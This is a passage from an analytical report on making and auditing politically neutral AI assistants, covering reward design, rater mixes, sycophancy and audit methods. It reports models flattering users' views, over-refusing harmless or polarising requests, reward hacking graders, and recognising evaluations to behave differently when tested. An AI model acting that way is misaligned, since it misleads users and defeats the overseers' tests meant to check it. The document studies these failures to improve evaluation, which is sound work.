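The neutrality requirement is harder to apply even-handedly. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and its other examples, such as critical race theory, also come from the left. In Raz's terms, the government has chosen a baseline, and people who reject it will not see the result as neutral. The requirement also focuses on neutrality of aim, so a company could comply and still sell a slanted model.

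The order applies only to federal purchases, but it can affect public products because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two requirements into contracts for language models and to update their procurement procedures by 11 March 2026. Sellers must supply, among other things, an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. A company can show compliance in part by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results, which gives an advantage to companies that write their rules down.

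The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for documentation, but doesn't set a political baseline for signatories. The checklist *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* covers whether a specification explains how the model should handle conflicts between principles and instructions. It also covers whether the company has included the system prompts for all its products that use the model, and whether there is reason to suspect those prompts are not in use, such as a mismatch with prompts that outsiders have extracted. Checking the prompts this way would make a promise like OpenAI's easier to verify.

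### From a rule to a reward

A developer that publishes a neutrality rule still has to train the model to follow it. That training can take several stages, and each can lose part of what the rule meant.

| Stage | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Writes that attention should follow the evidence | The rule doesn't cover mixed questions of fact and value |
| Example answers | Shows the model good answers to imitate | The model copies the format, such as two equal paragraphs |
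| Graded criteria | Breaks the rule into points that a grader can check | The criteria reward what is easy to check |
| Reward | Combines the scores and trains the model to raise them | The model finds answers that score well but break the rule |

Suppose a developer's reward gives an answer one point each for mentioning both sides, stating how strong the evidence is, and avoiding loaded words. A user asks whether the proposed waiting period for AI companies would gain much time. One answer reads, "Supporters believe it would gain valuable time, while critics believe it would achieve little." It gets two points, for mentioning both sides and for its wording. Another reads, "It probably wouldn't gain much. One group's model estimates about two months, but that is very uncertain." It also gets two points, for stating the strength of the evidence and for its wording. The scores are equal even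 though the first answer is false balance and the second is a good answer, which a person who understood the rule could tell apart. The developer could fix this by giving more weight to evidence on factual questions, but then the grader would have to recognise which questions are factual.

One way to lose less is to train the model on the text of the rules. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply, and writes an answer. A second model, also given the rules, removes poor attempts. The developers train the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers, leaving the rules out of the prompt so that it learns to recall them. They then train it further, using a grader's scores as a reward. The method worked well on safety rules, but it is often clearer when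 to refuse a dangerous request than how much room to give a disputed forecast. OpenAI says such techniques help but are not a complete solution.

The grader can also misapply the rules. In a project on public input, OpenAI had people rank four answers to each prompt and built a model that ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. The company warned that the ranking would depend on which model was used, because the Spec leaves room for interpretation. The ranking model had also been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. A grader biased towards pleasant, agreeable answers could therefore favour them when it is meant to be checking for objectivity.

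*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests for such mismatches. It splits a developer's specification into separate statements, generates prompts that test each one, and has the developer's own models judge the answers. A company's models should at least follow its rules according to its own judge. The test covered 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 statements, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. A perfect score wouldn't prove that a model follows the rules, because the model and the judge might misread them in the same way, but a failure gives the developer a specific rule to fix.

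Disagreement between models can reveal unclear rules too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values. The models differed substantially on over 70,000 of them, and large differences tended to point to gaps or contradictions in the specifications. A developer could use the same method with requests about contested futures before training.

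Training can fall short even with a clear rule and a good grader. OpenAI usually writes its Spec for the behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the Spec. No training process can cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, for example because it has learned to write two paragraphs whenever it sees the word "abortion".

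### When average approval rewards taking sides

Developers can ask people to rate answers, instead of grading them against rules, and train the model to raise the average rating. Whether this produces balanced answers depends on who does the rating.

In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, the liberal-voiced answer scored 0.75 with liberals and 0.47 with conservatives, while the balanced answer scored 0.69 and 0.68. If p is the share of raters who are liberal, the average scores are:

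- One-sided answer: 0.75p + 0.47(1 − p)
- Balanced answer: 0.69p + 0.68(1 − p)

The one-sided answer gains 0.06 from each liberal and loses 0.21 from each conservative. If p is the share of liberals, the two averages are equal when 0.06p = 0.21(1 − p), which gives p = 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%.

| Share of raters on the answer's side | One-sided answer | Balanced answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.685 |
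| 78% | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 90% | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.690 |

The figures for the conservative-voiced answer give the same threshold. A company would therefore reward balance over a slant unless nearly all its raters leaned the same way politically.

The result is worse if the model can identify which side a user is on. It can then give liberals the liberal answer and conservatives the conservative one, which does better with both groups than the balanced answer. By the same calculation, answering for the predicted side does better on average than the balanced answer if the predictions are right more than 78% of the time. A model with a long memory of someone's conversations might well be that accurate.

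Many developers ask raters which of two answers they prefer, but not how strongly, and this can lower the share of liberal raters needed for a liberal answer to win. Suppose every liberal prefers the liberal answer and every conservative prefers the balanced one. Because each preference counts equally, the liberal answer wins once liberals make up more than half the raters, even if conservatives dislike it far more than liberals like it. In practice, some liberals would prefer the balanced answer, which would raise the threshold.

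Rewarding the lower of the two sides' scores solves this problem. The one-sided answer then earns 0.47 and the balanced one 0.68, whatever the mix of raters. A model would also gain nothing by guessing each user's side, provided that people from both sides rate each answer. But the developer has to know which side every rater is on, and the reward protects only the groups whose scores it includes. If those groups are liberals and conservatives, supporters of a halt to AI development have no score of their own. Raters can also approve of inaccurate answers, so the developer needs a separate reward for accuracy.

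### Training for more than one viewpoint

Researchers have tried several alternatives to average approval. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) inferred groups of raters from their preferences, learned a separate reward model for each group, and trained a language model to please the least satisfied group. Compared with ordinary training, this improved results for the minority by about a third without making them worse for the majority. The groups disagreed about style, not politics, so the experiment shows that the method can protect a minority but not that it produces fair answers on disputed policies. The Habermas Machine's reward model also predicts each person's approval, but the machine uses these predictions to choose a group statement, not to train a general assistant.

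Rewarding an answer for the views it covers avoids having to sort raters into camps. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewarded a model for matching perspectives that people had written and for making each one distinct. After this training, a model with three billion parameters covered the human perspectives better than a general-purpose model with 20 billion. Encouragingly, the smaller model learned to give several views without a prompt that asked for them. But the reward doesn't measure whether an answer shows which views have good evidence, so it could teach false balance on factual questions.

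Training also needs candidate answers that differ. If all four answers recommend pacing, a rater who would have preferred a case for full speed has no way to show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. Deliberately generating varied answers made it easier for training methods to learn what different groups wanted. The team used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons, which other developers can use.

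In November 2025 Anthropic explained that it instead uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. This trait is simple for a grader to check, but it doesn't require the answer to be informative, and it defines neutrality only as a position between conservative and liberal.

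### How training goes wrong

Sycophancy is a predictable result of training on approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

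A developer can test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question as a supporter and as an opponent. Under OpenAI's rules, the factual content of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. The training reward has to compare the two answers, because each may look reasonable alone. For example, a model might give a supporter of full-speed AI development three good reasons to worry about China but give a supporter of a halt none of them.

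Penalising slant too heavily can teach a model to refuse needlessly. A refusal contains no loaded words and doesn't obviously favour either side, so a careless grader may score it well. Safety training has produced a similar problem. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, tested models on 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of them outright, apparently because it had learned to react to alarming words rather than to the request. A model trained on political questions could likewise learn to refuse questions because they contain the word "China". OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", and developers can discourage it by scoring unnecessary refusals as failures.

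Models may instead learn to write long answers that say very little. "AI development raises important questions about innovation and safety, and it is vital to consider all perspectives" would pass most tests for slant but gives the user no useful information. Training can also make answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with rewards from human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only on example answers, but produced much less varied text. A neutral assistant trained this way might repeat the same two arguments whenever AI policy comes up. Rewarding specific reasons and evidence would help, as long as it doesn't just encourage longer answers.

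The hardest failure to notice is probably that training in balance doesn't carry over to new disputes. A model may learn from thousands of examples about abortion, guns and taxes that a fair answer has one paragraph for Democrats and one for Republicans. On the pace of AI, it might pair Sacks, who opposes government action to slow it, with a Democrat who wants product testing, and leave out the option of a halt. The answer would fit Anthropic's trait, since nobody could tell from it whether the model was conservative or liberal, but a supporter of a halt would find it one-sided.

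This prediction is based on how training works, not on an experiment, but a developer can test it. It could train a model on familiar party issues and then ask about disputes it left out, such as the pace of AI, a basic income or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. If the answers were fair on taxes and lopsided on AI, the model would have learned the two parties' positions without learning to look for the sides in a dispute. The developer would then need training examples with three or more positions, camps that cut across party lines, and forecasts backed by different amounts of evidence.

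## How can outsiders check what an assistant does?

A developer can run such tests itself, but users then have to trust the results it reports. Outsiders rarely see the training material. They can send an assistant questions and judge the answers, but their findings depend heavily on how they ask and who judges.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion questionnaire | Which side a model picks when it has to choose | How the model writes and advises when it doesn't |
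| Mirrored prompts from opposite sides | Whether both sides get equally good help | Whether the answers are accurate |
| LLM grader (a language model that scores answers against written criteria) | Slant in thousands of answers, at low cost | Whatever the grader overlooks |
| Ratings by people of different politics | Which answers readers see as slanted | Errors that readers can't spot |
| Large sample of writing tasks | How a model's stance varies by subject and task | Long conversations and effects on readers |
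| Tests in real user accounts | What people actually get, including the effects of memory | Why the answers differ |

### Questionnaires and the imagined asker

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots given a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 general election all landed at the centre or to the left of it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) instead compared models' choices on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with how parties had voted on them. It also found centre-left leanings, which persisted when the prompts were reworded.

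Changing who asks makes a much bigger difference. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans and varied only the sentence before each question.

| Who asks | Share of questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
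| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking the unlabelled questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models also gave the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that questionnaires partly measure sycophancy towards an imagined auditor.

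That is probably right, but it doesn't explain away the left lean. When the asker claimed to be a student doing civics homework, the answers hardly changed. When the asker claimed to be an "ordinary American" or a retiree, the answers moved right, but less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. A user who never mentions politics would therefore probably get left-leaning answers to these questions too. Some models may also have taken the asker's claim to be a Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this could account for part of the shift.

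Quizzes can themselves be slanted. The researchers counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the popular Political Compass test, so a model that agreed with everything would score as right-wing. The six models still scored left, so the flaw made their lean look smaller than it was.

### What a 30-word limit did

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

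But the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which left little room for a second side. It also told them to write at a ninth-grade level and not to title "the essay", which may have suggested that the Post wanted an argument. One replication got similar results with the same instructions but very different results without them.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
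| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's report | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Replication without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

On the fringe questions, few people in one of the parties would defend the answer the Post assigned to their side. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder notes that only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. The Post scored this as balance, so a model could improve its score through false balance.

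When AI judges scored the answers in the last row for whether they preferred one side, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with about 30% of Claude's. The replication therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. An answer can mention both sides and still lean towards one, so an auditor has to score both which sides it mentions and whether it prefers one.

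Some people want very short answers, and it is reasonable to test how a model handles such requests. The Post's figures describe that situation, and it would be a mistake to read them as a model's general lean. They are also imprecise, because with 30 questions a single answer changes the result by 3.3 percentage points, the whole difference between Claude and Grok.

### Mirrored prompts

Anthropic tests a model by sending it pairs of prompts on the same subject, one written from the left and one from the right, and comparing the two answers. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026 Anthropic gave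 Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95%.

The next version, Opus 4.8, gave one-sided answers to 43% of the Post's questions. Besides the word limit, the tests differ in what they count as fair. A model that writes an equally good one-sided essay for each user can do very well on mirrored prompts because it treats the two users alike, but the Post would count both essays as slanted. Anthropic therefore has separate scores for whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and how often the model refuses.

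Auditors who use mirrored prompts also have to decide which requests count as opposites. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic pairs a left-leaning request with a right-leaning one. An auditor testing how an assistant handles the pace of AI would learn very little from one prompt written for Democrats and one for Republicans.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI published its method in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic that range from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by looking for five things:

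- language that dismisses the user's viewpoint
- language that amplifies the user's slant
- political opinions that the model presents as its own
- more room for one side where several are legitimate
- refusals without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

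None of the five criteria measures accuracy, so a model could invent a figure for each side of a dispute and still get an excellent score. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, so the evaluation could not have detected the partisan sites that chatbots cited as local news in 2026.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 5% were political, close to the share Anthropic found for Claude's US conversations, the estimate would mean that fewer than one in 500 political responses (0.2%) showed bias. That is still low, but it depends on what the grader counts as bias.

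### Graders with blind spots

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how much results can depend on the grader. When GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 of the company's prompts, its grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one only remarked that the issue was complex and contested, while Claude failed such pairs. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers had comparable substance. Claude's standard is better for judging an assistant that people use to think, but a company that grades with its own model should expect people to ask whether that model favours its own answers.

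Graders can also misjudge a text's political leaning. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" content and only 2.0% of "far right" content. Labelling a whole article is probably harder than comparing two answers to the same question, but an auditor who relies on a grader should still first compare its judgments with those of people from each side, and then have people read the answers on which two graders disagree.

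### Asking readers

People can also judge slant directly. Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans compare them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models, which the company advertises as unbiased, had the second strongest.

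Democrats saw the lean too, which is good evidence that it exists, since they had no obvious reason to complain about it. The answers were also anonymous, which is important because reputation affects ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Even after using the model, they gave ratings that reflected what the page had led them to expect. If Westwood's participants had known which answers came from Elon Musk's company, many would probably have based their ratings on the name.

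Perceived slant shares the main weakness of maximum equal approval because, as Hall says, readers can find a false answer neutral and a true one slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less bias and trusted the answers more, but the answers used words such as "complex" and "careful consideration" more often. An auditor can't tell from the ratings alone whether the answers had become fairer or just more cautious. Such surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

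### 148,302 Swedish texts

Most people ask an assistant to write something rather than to give its opinion, so a team led by Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's election in September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 political issues with 77 tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which produced 148,302 texts across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal.

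With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in support on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

This last result probably reflects the prompts more than the models. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a supportive essay is what the user requested. Scores on two of the issues also suggest this. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though a person who supported one would usually oppose the other. The models seem to have gone along with whatever the prompt proposed, so an auditor should test each proposal with prompts worded for and against it.

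Grok's answers were against the third gender (−0.46) and strongly for repeal (+1.92). They were also much more favourable than the others' to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 compared with −0.03).

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports this as a finding that the models favoured no party.

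A cautious model could hardly have scored otherwise on this measure. The parties' positions were all −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 each time and be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The average distances in the study ran from 1.45 to 1.92. The results for single issues are much more informative, but they depend on Gemini's labels, and the researchers had not yet finished checking a sample of those by hand.

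The team sent every prompt in a fresh conversation and plans to study chat history next. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory did use real accounts, and it found a lean too small for any user to notice. A good audit has to combine several methods because none covers everything.

### An audit for contested futures

Nearly all these tests use disputes between established parties. A seven-step audit of how an assistant handles contested futures could include their best features.

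1. **Choose disputes that don't follow party lines.** The pace of AI is one, and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight is probably another. People from each camp should help to list the camps, so that the auditor doesn't leave one out.
2. **Write mirrored prompts.** Each camp gets a prompt with the same request in the same tone, and another version states no view. Half the prompts should propose a change and half should propose doing without it. Some should ask for a piece of writing, so that they don't look like a survey.
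3. **Separate factual claims from value claims.** For each dispute, the auditor writes down what the evidence supports, how strongly, and which questions it can't settle. This answer key has to exist before anyone reads the assistant's answers.
4. **Score accuracy, coverage and weight separately.** Accuracy is the share of factual claims that are correct. Coverage is the share of the main considerations that appear. Weight is whether the answer conveys how much support each factual position has.
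5. **Test long conversations and memory.** The same question should come up at the start of a conversation, after 20 turns with a user who keeps pushing one way, and in volunteers' own accounts with memory on and off.
6. **Include questions where the maker has a stake.** The auditor can put a question about a safety bill to the assistant of the company that drafted it and to its rivals' assistants, then swap the company names and ask again.
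7. **Measure readers' views before and after.** Some people discuss the dispute with the assistant while a control group discusses something else. Both groups should also answer factual questions, so the auditor can see whether people whose views changed had learned anything true.

A shift in readers' views is suspicious mainly if readers know no more than before, or if their views move in the opposite direction from those of participants in a deliberative poll. DeliberationBench makes this second comparison.

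### One item, scored

For example, three users ask, "Would a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days give people much more time to make AI safe?" One says they want AI development to go at full speed, one wants a set pace, and one wants a halt. The answer key contains the two-month estimate from one group's model and notes that it is very uncertain. It also lists six main considerations, two from each camp. An answer gets one point for weight if it gives the estimate and another if it says how uncertain the estimate is. The scores below are invented.

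| | Wants full speed | Wants a set pace | Wants a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4 of 4 claims | 5 of 5 claims | 4 of 5 claims |
| Coverage | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Weight | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Conclusion | "Probably not much" | "It would buy valuable time" | "Probably not much" |

The user who supported a set pace got the worst answer. Every claim in it was correct and it covered as much as the others, but it left out the one estimate that would have disappointed that user. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked this answer tied for first. A mirrored test that compared only the supporters of full speed and of a halt would have missed the problem, because both heard the same conclusion.

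The averages are 93% for accuracy, 67% for coverage and 67% for weight. Averages alone would hide the differences between camps, so the auditor should also report the largest gap, which here is the full two points for weight. The auditor also has to repeat the item with many wordings, because one set of answers can't show whether the assistant makes this omission regularly or made it by chance.

### How many answers a small slant needs

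Suppose that judges read each mirrored pair without knowing which user got which answer, and pick the better one. If the assistant treats two camps alike, each camp's answer should win half the time. If one camp's answers really win a share of 0.5 + d, the number of pairs an auditor needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 2 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a slant of this size, and the 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss.

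| True share of wins for one camp | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 800 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 51% | about 20,000 |

The Princeton team's estimate for ChatGPT's memory corresponds to about 53%, so a 30-question test would almost certainly miss a slant that small.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but answers about the same dispute tend to resemble one another. An auditor might use 2,200 pairs, 110 on each of 20 disputes, to test whether an assistant generally favours the more cautious side. A modest correlation of 0.05 between pairs on the same dispute would reduce the effective sample by a factor of 1 + 109 × 0.05, or 6.45, to about 340, which is enough to detect a share of about 58%. Spreading the same 2,200 pairs over 220 disputes, with ten pairs each, would give an effective sample of about 1,500, enough to detect a share of about 54%.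 Adding disputes is therefore usually better than rewording old ones.

Measuring effects on readers takes more resources. If people's answers on a 100-point scale typically change by 20 points between two surveys for various reasons (a standard deviation of 20), detecting an average effect of two points takes about 1,600 people in each of the assistant and control groups.

### Who should audit, and with what access?

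Developers know their products best and can test a model before release, as Anthropic does. But they choose the definition of bias, the prompts and the grader for those tests, and they have a financial stake in questions about the pace of AI. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall observes that until better tools exist, technology executives are in effect left to decide their models' ideological direction.

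Governments could audit assistants instead, but officials have a stake in how an assistant describes their policies. An agency that can punish a company for slanted answers can also use that power to push for answers that flatter the government. Governments would probably help most by guaranteeing access for independent auditors and leaving the scoring to them.

The best auditor is probably a group whose members disagree. The advisers to the 2021 climate poll, who included oil companies and environmental groups, vetted one briefing together. Supporters of full speed, pacing and a halt could likewise agree on an answer key and publish any points they couldn't settle. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction by working with three outside organisations, The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, on a review of how its models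 handle free expression, including political conversations. But a company that picks its own reviewers can also drop them, so some of the funding and appointments should come from outside the company.

Auditors can do a good deal with ordinary paid access to a model, as the Chalmers team did. For the rest they need the developer's help:

- the exact version of the model, because a name such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model next month
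- the system prompts, memory and search tools of the consumer product, which access through a programming interface usually leaves out
- notice of changes, so that they can repeat the audit
- counts of how often people ask about each subject, without the conversations themselves
- permission to use many test accounts without the company knowing which ones they are

### Tuning a model to pass

The last item on that list matters because a developer can train for a test. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading method, so anyone can repeat the evaluation. But any company can also train on the prompts until its model does well on them and no better on anything else. Auditors can publish their method and last year's questions while keeping this year's secret.

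A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody intended that. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with the company that this wasn't yet distorting results much, but expects later models to get better at recognising tests. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment had already guessed from the multiple-choice format that a researcher was asking.

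To check whether an assistant behaves differently when a question looks like a test, auditors can ask the same thing twice, once as an obvious test and once inside an ordinary request, such as help with a letter to a newspaper about the waiting period. They can also compare the test answers with answers to similar questions that volunteers have donated from their own accounts. If the assistant is noticeably fairer when the question looks like a test, the audit score describes how it behaves for auditors, and the auditor should publish the size of the difference alongside the score.

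Bland answers also fail when scored for coverage and weight, because they contain no considerations and no estimate. But such scores could push a developer towards long lists of considerations, each with its own estimate. The best check on that is to ask people who have used the assistant what the evidence suggests about the waiting period. If they can't say, the answer didn't help them, even if it scored well.
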